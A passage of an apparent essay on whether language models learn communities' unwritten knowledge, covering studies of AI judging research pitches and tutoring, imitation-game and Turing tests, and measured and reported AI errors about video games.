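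The results are less encouraging for the idea that general reading is enough. Eleven leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, averaged 31.1% even with written criteria from experts. Six never put a pitch in the lowest tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to training on human preferences. The general models did much better at picking which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a model trained on journal decisions. So the general models had already learned a good deal about which ideas the field prefers, but not where it draws the lines between tiers. Similarly, the editors roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the lines in different places.

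### Explaining what expert tutors do

Cho and colleagues tested whether a model can also put experts' unstated knowledge into words. They used 700 real conversations, collected by other researchers, between maths tutors and pupils in the first five grades. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that he has ten left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

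The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply, and condensed the answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the experts' own explanation. They then gave 320 of the conversations, with both replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but restricted to exactly three steps.

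In the first test, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes, using one of the guides or none. Their score was how far their replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake, averaged over usefulness and caring.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guide | Novices' replies: points below the expert |
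|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations did best in both tests, with a statistically significant lead over the experts' own explanation. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations. With only one to three, the quality of the replies was unstable and no better than the experts', but with enough conversations it rose above the experts' and levelled off. They take this as a sign that the model was learning how experts decide and not just copying their style, though a model might also need several examples to learn a style.

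Most of the advantage over the experts' explanation was in tone. Among the novices, the two guides differed by 0.82 points on caring, but not significantly on usefulness. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices with this guide began with something like "Good try". Experts evidently do encourage pupils too, but in their version, a framework drawn from interviews with them, encouragement is only one option in a long list. This looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can easily write down once somebody notices it.

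The format may also have put the experts at a disadvantage. When GPT-4o had to keep to three steps, its guide was no longer significantly better than theirs in either test. In the first test, general tip sheets from two American colleges, which do not mention maths, scored about as well overall as GPT-4o's best guide. The guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher than them for usefulness, but one of the tip sheets produced more caring replies.

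Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the guides, wrote the replies in the first test and did the scoring. Its replies without any guide came within 0.04 points of the human experts', so the scale may miss much of what makes an expert's reply better. The main results held when another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, did the scoring, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each carried out the whole first test. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote guides that did not improve its replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies and ranked them much as GPT-4o did, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation for usefulness was only 0.54. The study covers one subject and a single short session, and Cho and colleagues did not measure whether any pupil learned more.

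### Standards that change and decisions nobody records

A model can learn from past decisions how a community has applied its standards, but not necessarily when the community would make an exception or change them. Gong and colleagues found that a model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles still scored higher than the editors' majority vote, but it labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional" because the journals had since become more selective. Retraining corrects this only after the journals have changed. Gong and colleagues also warn that a model trained on past acceptances may learn journals' preference for safe, incremental work and so underrate radical ideas.

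Defenders of text can reply that human members also learn from past cases, and that communities often argue about exceptions in writing. Suppose regulars on a chess forum agree that it is rude to play on when a queen down, and then somebody asks about very fast games, in which the opponent may run out of time. A model could learn more about the norm from one long argument about this than from a thousand threads that repeat the norm. This answers the objection for exceptions that members have already discussed. When a new exception comes up, a model can only predict the members' decision, which settles what the norm is. Collins and Evans suggest that even a human interactional expert's command of a practice's language would deteriorate or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners. A model would similarly need a steady supply of new text from people who still play.

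The other objection is that many communities leave no usable record of their decisions. Journals have sorted research for decades, but the expert tutors' replies exist only because researchers asked for them. Gong and colleagues, who tested only social sciences, suggest that grant awards, hiring and venture capital might also provide suitable records. Cho and colleagues propose customer-support chats and notes of client meetings. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, a model can learn from the checks instead. But climbers who turn back because the snow feels wrong may never mention it to anyone outside their party, and no computer can check whether they were right.

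A forum's text can show even what its regulars choose not to answer. When they ignore a certain kind of post, the thread remains with no replies, and a model could learn to predict which posts will get none. Developers would have to keep many such threads in the training data, and the model would have to distinguish posts that regulars chose to ignore from posts that nobody happened to see.

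## Whether members can tell a model from one of their own

If a community's unwritten knowledge shows in how its members talk, they ought to notice when someone lacks it. Sociologists test this with the imitation game. It began as a parlour game in which a hidden man and woman pretended to be each other. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested giving the pretender's part to a machine, which led to the Turing test. Sociologists later gave the part back to people to find out how well outsiders can pass as members of a group, and some now give it to language models.

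### How the game works

In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila describe a version with three roles. The judge and the "non-pretender" both belong to the group, and a language model plays the pretender. The judge makes up the questions, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what a climber or a programmer ought to know. For each question, the judge sees both answers without knowing who wrote which, picks the one that seems to come from the fellow member, rates their confidence and explains the choice.

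In the version that Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used in Finland, confidence runs from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (completely certain). A judgement with a rating of 1 counts as undecided, whichever answer the judge picked. The researchers then calculate the identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judgement is correct and 0 if the judges do no better than chance. A negative ratio means they mistook the pretender for the member more often than they got it right. A ratio near zero may mean that most judges admitted they couldn't tell, or that they chose confidently and were wrong about as often as right. The separate counts of right, wrong and undecided judgements help distinguish these cases.

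A ratio also needs something to compare it with. *The Modified Imitation Game* describes two conditions that provide this in a test on blindness. In the "identify" condition, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person who is pretending to be blind. The "chance" condition reverses this, with a sighted judge and a blind pretender. According to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, the blind were better at passing as sighted than the sighted were at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%. Blind people spend their lives talking to sighted people, but few sighted people spend much time talking to the blind. Similarly, according to Cardiff University's *Publications* page, colour-blind people can pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch cannot pass as having it, because they have had little contact with the few who do.

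Passing as a member therefore seems to depend much more on how much of the group's talk the pretender has absorbed than on having had the experiences it describes. This favours language models, which have processed a great deal of written talk but had none of the experiences.

### A sociologist among physicists

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) also reports a test of whether Collins could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) gives the details. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The identification ratio was therefore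 (0 − 2) / 9, about −0.22.

Some retellings give other numbers. Rivelles's blog post *Another hoax in physics?* (2006) says seven physicists chose Collins, but Collins's own accounts agree with a news agency report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006). The post also quotes questions put to the respondents. One was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if the mirrors at the ends of a detector's two arms carried equal and opposite electric charges. Answering it takes no calculation. An electric field pointing diagonally between the arms would push one mirror outwards and the other inwards, lengthening one arm and shortening the other.

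The test conditions favoured Collins. Collins and Evans explain that the researchers banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Nobody asked personal questions either, such as who had supervised a respondent's PhD or what he wore. Collins and Evans do not treat passing as a requirement for interactional expertise, partly because real tests are messy.

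*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objected that a single mathematical problem would expose a sociologist posing as a physicist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do without mathematics when talking in meetings or refereeing papers, and that many do not need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had passed the test.

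Collins repeated the test in 2015, by which time he had been attending only about one of the field's meetings a year. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions. This time the respondents also included three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers graded each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics") without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

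| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly the same mark as they gave their colleagues, and marked the physicists from neighbouring fields well below him. This weakens the reviewer's second objection but does not refute it, because a referee also has to check a paper's calculations and data handling. The last column, which matters more for newcomers, shows that markers with no connection to the field gave everyone between 17 and 20, so they could not tell the experts from the others. Two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern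 did little better.

Collins also made a mistake on a question about what noise a future detector would avoid by being underground. He thought the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were more serious. Collins had missed the change, and at first he thought the physicists were wrong. His total score was still within two points of theirs.

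This mistake counts against the view that conversation is always more up to date than the written record. Collins illustrates the change by quoting papers from 2000 and 2011, so it was in print by the time of the test. Collins had learned the subject in conversation and was out of date, while a model trained on the later literature might have answered correctly.

However, none of the eight questions tested the knowledge that Collins most regretted losing, which was knowing how seriously to take each physicist. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. He knew only about 20 of the 45 people who wrote them, and a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could follow the technical points, but without knowing the writers he often could not judge how seriously to take them. When he told one physicist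 that an argument seemed weird, the physicist agreed, but said it was perhaps less so considering who had made it. Physicists used the same kind of judgement when they ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, because by then he had lost credibility with them. A model could therefore match Collins's score without having the knowledge that Collins and Thorne think models lack.

### Climbers and programmers question a model

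In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, a pilot study by Segersven and Arminen (2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber. They could ask anything they thought would tell the two apart. OpenAI released the model in 2023, so the results may not hold for current models.

Segersven and Mannila summarise a study in which ChatGPT passed as a climber in several areas of conversation. They report that its jargon and knowledge of climbing were convincing. It fell short on experience, especially bodily experience, and did not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

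Blind people have never seen anything, yet they pass as sighted most of the time. If Collins is right about them, the most obvious explanation, that a model has no body and has never been afraid of falling, should not be enough to give it away. Another possible explanation is that climbers write less about fear than about routes and equipment. Post-training could also be responsible, since it teaches models to give helpful general advice, and a paragraph on how to manage fear does not sound like a climber recalling one bad afternoon on a ledge. If either of these last two explanations is right, better data or a different prompt should help, but the pilot does not show which is right.

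In December 2025, Segersven and Mannila also published an example from a game with professional programmers. The judge asked what the respondents do when they get stuck on a programming task. The model listed steps: understand the problem, check the error messages, break the problem into smaller parts, search the documentation, and ask colleagues if necessary. The human programmer wrote that it depends on the problem, and described looking through existing code or using a search engine before asking a colleague who might know.

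The judge correctly chose the second answer and gave two reasons: programming problems vary, so the answer should not be straightforward, and the commas in the model's answer made it read like a list, which suggested AI. Only the first reason draws on experience of programming. Prompting the model to avoid lists might have removed the second. The model's answer also contains no errors, and a beginner might well find it the more useful of the two.

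### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen expected ordinary Finns to be hard to imitate. Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as majority Finns. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. Before the test, the researchers therefore registered a prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance.

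They ran the test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. Participants came from a database of volunteers at Tampere University, and 36 of them finished. Each played judge in one game while playing respondent in another. Judges could ask about anything, had no time limit and had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict.

The researchers described the experiment to a model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the role. In the resulting prompt, the model was to play a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone. It was to use everyday expressions and some incomplete sentences, forget details now and then, and avoid lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. They acknowledge that this may have helped the model, because judges could not use length as a clue.

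The prediction failed. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the identification ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. The judges also made 178 judgements on individual questions, of which 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. Most of these judges were willing to choose, unlike the physicists who judged Collins.

The researchers count the model as passing if the final ratio does not differ significantly from zero, which is more likely when the test is small. Across the 36 games the standard deviation was 0.97, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The test therefore rules out the possibility that judges nearly always recognise the model, but not that they have a modest ability to do so.

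Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the 178 judgements by what the judge had mainly relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily experience and contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
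| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The two researchers first classified the judgements separately and disagreed on 69 of them, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much. The result for language is harder to dismiss, because half the judges began with language and it led them to the wrong answer far more often than the right one.

The main reason was colloquial Finnish, which sixteen judges mentioned in 23 judgements, always as a sign that the writer was human. They were right in 2 of those cases, undecided in 6 and wrong in 15. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate how the clue misled judges with an exchange in which the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer used a spoken form of the verb "go", left out a comma and advised not worrying so much about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise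 earlier and investing in Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of its missing comma and colloquial wording.

The judges assumed that a model would write formal Finnish, but the prompt had asked for casual language and the model could produce it. The human respondents had no such instructions. They were taking part in a university study, and those who registered had an average age of 37, so some may well have written more carefully than the young phone user the model was playing. In earlier games with human pretenders, language had been the most reliable clue because outsiders tend to slip up in the local style. This clue misleads judges when a model has mastered the style. A judge on a chess forum who relied on tone to identify the regulars might choose the model for the same reason.

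In the climbing pilot, judges identified the model by its answers about bodily experience, but in Finland this subject made no difference either way. ChatGPT 5.2 may describe such experiences better than ChatGPT-4 did. However, there were only 14 judgements of this kind, and the judges asked about everyday life, not a specialised physical skill. A new test with climbers is needed to show whether the weakness has gone.

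In Collins's picture of groups within groups, being an ordinary Finn belongs near the top, among the abilities most people in a society share. The Finnish test is good evidence that a model can reproduce casual conversation at that level, even in a less widely used language, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could pass among Finnish physicists.

### When the judges are the general public

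Most Turing tests ask the judge to identify a human rather than a member of a particular group. The psychologists Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent ones and reported them in 2025 and, in the journal *PNAS*, in 2026. In the 2025 paper, judges held five-minute conversations and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had an elaborate prompt. This is an identification ratio of −0.46, meaning that judges chose the model more often than the real person. Segersven and Henttonen point out that the participants in these tests were in the United States, the conversations were in English, and the models passed only with such a prompt, which researchers had written.

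The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test* reports on an earlier experiment by the same group, in which the judges mostly cited language style and social and emotional cues. The Finnish judges also relied heavily on style, which misled them.

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with GPT-4 Turbo: with no time limit, all but one of their judges identified the model. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark. They read Turing as saying that a machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man. The two studies used different models and different rules, so the time limit alone may not explain the disagreement.

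*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to judge whole discussions instead of single respondents. They read a real Reddit discussion beside an artificial one on the same topic, written by Llama 3 or GPT-4o, and mistook the artificial one for the real one 39% of the time, a ratio of about 0.22. With Llama 3 alone, they were wrong 44% of the time, a ratio of 0.12. Participants could not question anyone, and the study tested whether readers find such discussions realistic. A regular who knew the forum's old arguments might have noticed what other readers missed.

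None of these results shows how often members of a specialised community would mistake a model for one of their own. Collins's 2015 test suggests that people outside a field are poor judges of who belongs to it.

### What a pass shows

Jones told Popular Science, in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, that a major criticism of the Turing test is that it takes a "super behaviorist perspective" on intelligence, equating being intelligent with displaying intelligent behaviour. This criticism matters less when a community is judging whether a reply sounds like one of its own, because climbers, for example, can decide that without deciding whether the writer thinks.

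A more serious problem is that judges decide who seems to be a member, not whose answers are correct. Segersven and Henttonen did not score the answers for accuracy, and a question such as what advice to give oneself at the age of ten has no correct answer. Even when a question has one, a mistake may not expose the pretender, since real members make mistakes too. A model that recommended chasing the queen with the g-pawn might fool a judge who did not work through the moves. A flawless reply could make a judge suspicious, especially in a forum where most people answer in a hurry.

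Segersven and Henttonen argue that whether a model passes as a member depends on at least four things: the model's competence in the domain, its prompt, the signs of expertise that members share, and what the judges know about AI. Only the first concerns how much of the community's knowledge the model has acquired. A model may pass because the group has become inactive and its members no longer agree on what a member should know. It may also fail because its prompt makes it write like an assistant, in which case a different prompt could let it pass without adding to its knowledge.

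The judges' beliefs about AI also go out of date quickly. A Finnish judge who learned that models write good colloquial Finnish might stop treating slang as a sign of a human writer, and perhaps judge more accurately, so the same model could fail a test it had passed. Developers could then change the prompt again, so a result is valid only for a particular model, prompt and group of judges at a particular time.

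Even with these limits, a pass among experts would be some evidence, because judges who can ask whatever they like can look for gaps the researchers did not anticipate. If specialists repeatedly failed to expose a current model, it would be hard to maintain that its lack of socialisation shows in conversation. The studies so far have not been demanding enough to test this. Collins's judges were experts, but the pretender was human. The climbers questioned an old model, and the Finnish judges were not testing specialist knowledge.

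### A more decisive test

A better experiment would recruit established members of an active community as judges. The pretenders would include current models and people like Collins, who can discuss the practice fluently without being able to do it. Members would help write the model's prompt, and judges would play practice rounds with feedback so that they didn't rely on outdated ideas about how models write. Researchers could then show some judges the original answers and others the same answers edited into a uniform style. If only the judges who saw the originals recognised the model, they identified it by its style rather than its grasp of the subject.

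The judges should also be able to follow up on an answer. Collins and Evans reproduce an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, about a 40-metre prototype. Barish argued that the prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the greater length of the 4-kilometre detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which puts more light into the arms and which the larger detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that some noise could depend on power recycling, though he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Collins suggests that readers who have followed his explanation of the physics stop before his question and try to think of it themselves. Seven fixed questions by email would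 not test this ability to think of the next objection.

A separate panel of experts would mark every answer for accuracy without trying to guess who wrote it. The questions should also cover the knowledge Collins had lost by 2015, such as which members' opinions carry weight and which new claims are not worth reading. The panel would need to collect members' answers to these independently and keep them inaccessible to the model, which might otherwise repeat a written verdict.

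Such a test would need more games than the Finnish one. If the results varied as much, researchers would need a little over 80 games for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.3. They should also decide beforehand how close to zero the ratio must be for a pass, and run enough games to show that it falls within that range.

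## What models get right and wrong about a particular game

A model that passes as a member of a community may still give wrong answers, and checking those answers usually takes experts. Part of this checking is easier for video games because the software sets the rules, so anyone with a copy of a game can check how much damage a crossbow does. Strategy, slang and manners come from the players, and a model can learn those only from what players write. Researchers can therefore test a model's knowledge of the rules separately from its knowledge of the community.

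### Five layers of game knowledge

Experienced players' knowledge of a game falls into roughly five layers. The table illustrates them with an imaginary crossbow in an online game. A patch is an update that developers make to a game after its release.

| Layer | Example question | What settles it | How much players and developers write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | How much damage does the crossbow do? | The software | Nearly everything for a popular game, mostly in wikis; little for a small one |
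| Current version | Does it still do that after this week's patch? | The software, once updated | Developers publish patch notes, but older guides and posts stay online |
| Prevailing strategy | Is the crossbow worth using? | Win rates and strong players' choices, for the time being | A great deal, but it dates quickly |
| Conventions among players | Is it rude to shoot people while they trade? | The players, who may disagree from one server to the next | Some, mostly after somebody breaks one |
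| Feel | How far ahead of a moving target should I aim? | Practice | Very little, in phrases such as "it feels heavy" |

A game's software gives definite answers only to questions about its mechanics and current version. In chess, a program can also settle questions of strategy, such as whether to push the g-pawn. Most video games have no such program, and the best weapon may depend on what other players are using that month.

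In Collins's terms, feel is largely somatic tacit knowledge and conventions are collective. Unwritten mechanics and strategies that a team keeps secret before a tournament are relational. The layers also depend on one another. If a patch halves the crossbow's damage, a guide that recommends the crossbow becomes bad advice, even if it never states the damage figure.

### Mistakes that players and reviewers have reported

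In 2025 the journalist Stephen Totilo reported in his newsletter, Game File, that Google was giving players false tips about Trash Goblin, a small game from the British studio Spilt Milk. Players chip debris off trinkets, restore them and sell them in a shop, and they cannot damage a trinket however carelessly they chip. According to Al-Sibai, in *Google's AI Is Committing a Unique Evil*, Totilo asked Google whether players could damage a trinket. AI Overviews, the feature that puts AI-written summaries in Google's search results, answered "Yes" and warned him to take care with the debris attached directly to the trinket. Engadget's *Hitman on iOS, martial arts survival and other new indie games* adds that the studio also got wrong answers when it tested the feature. Some correct answers came with the wrong source, and others were about another game.

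The false tip is a reasonable guess for someone who has never played. Chipping at a fragile object can usually break it, in life and in other games. Anyone who plays Trash Goblin soon learns that chipping can't break the objects there, but has little reason to post this online. This is close to what Collins calls mismatched saliences.

Far more has been written about Pokémon, but Google's AI Overview still made a similar mistake. Creative Bloq's *Google AI Overview gets Pokémon facts wrong, gamers are infuriated* describes a player who asked where to find the loaded dice in *Pokémon Sword and Shield*. The AI Overview directed the player to a spot behind the Celadon Department Store. Players pointed out that the item isn't in that game. Celadon is a city in other Pokémon games, and the loaded dice first appeared in a later one, so the answer seems to combine at least two games that the player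 had not asked about.

Microsoft's Gaming Copilot is an assistant that people can talk to while they play. Microsoft announced a test version for Windows computers in September 2025, in *Gaming Copilot (Beta) coming to Windows PC*, and reviewers soon tried it on a new handheld gaming PC. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Thinks Gamers Don't Actually Want to Play Their Games* reports two wrong answers about the controls in *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*. Copilot told the reviewer to swap weapons with an item wheel opened by a shoulder button, but the game uses the directional pad. It also said that players lean around corners by nudging the thumbstick, but they have to click it. An answer about *Hades II* was correct but incomplete. Copilot said that players earn a resource called Kudos by completing more runs, but didn't mention that they can also get it by selling items to a trader.

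Tom's Guide's *After trying out Gaming Copilot on the ROG Xbox Ally* was more positive and found the answers about *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* mostly correct. Copilot recognised the game and the Harlem neighbourhood, but it mistook the East River for the Hudson and placed the player downtown when he was on the East Side. During a fight, it recommended using gadgets, following the on-screen prompts and staying on the move. The reviewer considered this good advice for beginners, but it would suit many other action games, so it is weak evidence of game-specific knowledge.

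Copilot could also search for public information through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and combine it with a player's Xbox data, according to Spiel Times' *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI now assists PC players with in-game challenges*. The controls of a major release are presumably easy to find online, so the mistakes about *Indiana Jones* probably did not come from a lack of text. Both reviews describe an early version. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would wind down Copilot on phones and stop developing it for consoles, as GeekWire reported. According to Neowin's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is being retired on Xbox*, the announcement did not mention the Windows version.

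These reports show that such mistakes happen but not how often, because people share bad answers more readily than good ones. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cites an analysis for the New York Times that found AI Overviews were right about 90% of the time. That figure is for questions in general, and accuracy could be much lower for a game that few people have written about.

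Some answers reported as mistakes may be correct. A reader of Game File wrote that an AI had said the player must defeat 47 Metroids in *Metroid II*, but that a video of the game showed the answer was 39. The game's counter starts at 39, but eight more Metroids hatch near the end, which makes 47 in all.

### Missing, old and borrowed text

Wrong answers about games can come from three different problems with the text:

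- **Missing text:** nobody has written the answer anywhere the model could learn it or look it up. Small games are the most exposed to this.
- **Old text:** people have written the answer many times, but for an earlier version of the game.
- **Borrowed text:** the answer is true of a different game, or of a similar item in the same game.

A wrong answer can involve more than one of these problems. In the Trash Goblin case, the relevant text was probably missing and the model used a rule from elsewhere instead. A simple way to investigate a wrong answer is to paste the correct page into the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it had never learned the fact or the search had not found it. If it repeats the mistake, more text alone will not help.

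When there is little text on a question, a single page can decide the answer. PC Gamer's *Those erroneous search results were just the AI doing its job* reports that Google explained a notorious 2024 AI Overview by saying the system had linked to one of the only websites dealing with the question. That website had republished a piece of satire.

A similar thing happened in August 2026 with *Operation Octo*, a small game by a single developer. TechSpot (2026) reports that Google's AI gave a player the name of an unreleased character, "Vantage Tripod", which the developer said existed only in a private document. Nobody has established where the name came from. After the developer posted about it on Reddit, Google's AI gave the same name and cited that post. The developer said that the AI's answers about the game were unusually specific, and suggested that this was because there was little online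 speculation about it. When little has been written about a game, a model can have fewer errors to copy, provided that the existing text is correct.

### Measured accuracy on Minecraft

Measurements of models' accuracy on a particular game are much rarer than anecdotes. The most detailed come from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tested 27 models on Minecraft, a game of mining, building and survival. A language model wrote 700 questions, each with a short scenario, that could be answered from 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. One question described a player taming a horse and asked what a skeleton horse drops when killed (bones).

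The models answered once from memory and once with five passages retrieved from the wiki. Three language models, one of which was also being tested, marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. In a small sample, they agreed with human markers at least as well as the humans agreed with one another.

From memory, the models averaged 24.3%. They attempted about nine in ten questions, so most of their answers were wrong or incomplete. With retrieval, they averaged 68.5%. The search found the right passage for 91% of the questions, so failed searches can explain at most 9 of the 31.5 points the models still lost. They lost the rest on questions where the search had found the right passage. Strict marking may explain some of that remaining loss, because the three markers' average scores differed by up to 12 points.

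The test shows that many of these models were generally familiar with Minecraft but did not know the details. The percentages do not measure how often a typical player would get a wrong answer, because the questions came from randomly chosen passages, while players probably ask more about popular subjects, which models may know better. The models tested were also mostly small or medium-sized, and none were leading models from late 2026.

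Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions about things that appeared in the wiki after March 2025, which neither the models nor the search could answer. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, gave a made-up figure of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as correct, because an item's absence from older sources does not prove that it doesn't exist.

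The table gives results for five of the models and the average for all 40 set-ups. There are more set-ups than models because 13 models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The figures for Qwen3.5 are from the test without reasoning. The last two columns show how often a model's response to one of the 300 questions was that it lacked the answer.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval | Admitted not knowing, from memory | Admitted not knowing, with retrieval |
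|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 54.1% | 76.2% | 3.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 37.7% | 73.9% | 43.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 26.5% | 68.1% | 17.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 22.4% | 77.2% | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 14.7% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 56.7% |
| Average of all 40 set-ups | 24.3% | 68.5% | 17.1% | 56.4% |

Qwen3.5 27B recalled less about Minecraft than the average model but had the highest accuracy with retrieval, so knowing a game and reading its wiki are evidently different abilities. It seldom indicated when the wiki lacked an answer. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether mentioning this would help.

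Letting the models run up to two more rounds of retrieval hardly changed their accuracy (69.3%), but the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer for lack of information fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at first declined to answer a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it based its answer on a passage about the older Magma Cube.

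Models can sometimes guess new game mechanics correctly from older ones. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% from memory on the 300 questions, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. Thakur and colleagues attribute this score to such guesses. For example, a player who knows that iron tools accept a certain enchantment might guess that new copper tools accept it too. Experienced players also guess this way, but they can test their guesses in the game.

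When ten of the models repeated the test without the scenarios, the share of "don't know" answers rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. For most of the unanswerable questions, the search had returned a passage about the familiar scenario, which was relevant to the player's situation but did not contain the missing fact. Real players often describe their situation when they ask for help, so they may run into the same problem.

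### What a patch does to the answer

A model can have plenty of text about a game to learn from and still get the game wrong if most of that text is out of date. Suppose a patch lowers the crossbow's damage from 60 to 45, and the model's training data contains 9,000 posts with the old figure and 300 with the new one. Training rewards the model for matching these proportions, so it learns to give the old figure about 97% of the time. A system that always picks the most probable answer would give the old figure every time.

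If the model gives 60 a probability of 97% and 45 a probability of 3%, its average training loss on this number is about 0.14. If it reverses the two probabilities, which would be much better for today's players, its loss rises to about 3.3. Training on this text therefore pushes the model away from the current answer.

This simple calculation leaves out the wording of the question. Posts written after the patch may mention its number or name, while earlier posts are unlikely to. A model can learn to associate the patch with the new figure, so a question that names the patch may well produce that figure. A newcomer is unlikely to know which patch matters, or that there has been one.

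Retrieval can solve the problem if the search finds the patch notes. Let *r* be the probability that it does and *u* the probability that the model then uses them correctly. If it otherwise falls back on its training, the probability of getting the new figure is:

*ru* + 0.03 × (1 − *ru*)

If *r* is 0.91, as in the Minecraft test, and *u* is 0.95, the model gives the new figure about 87% of the time. If *r* is only 0.45, this drops to about 45%.

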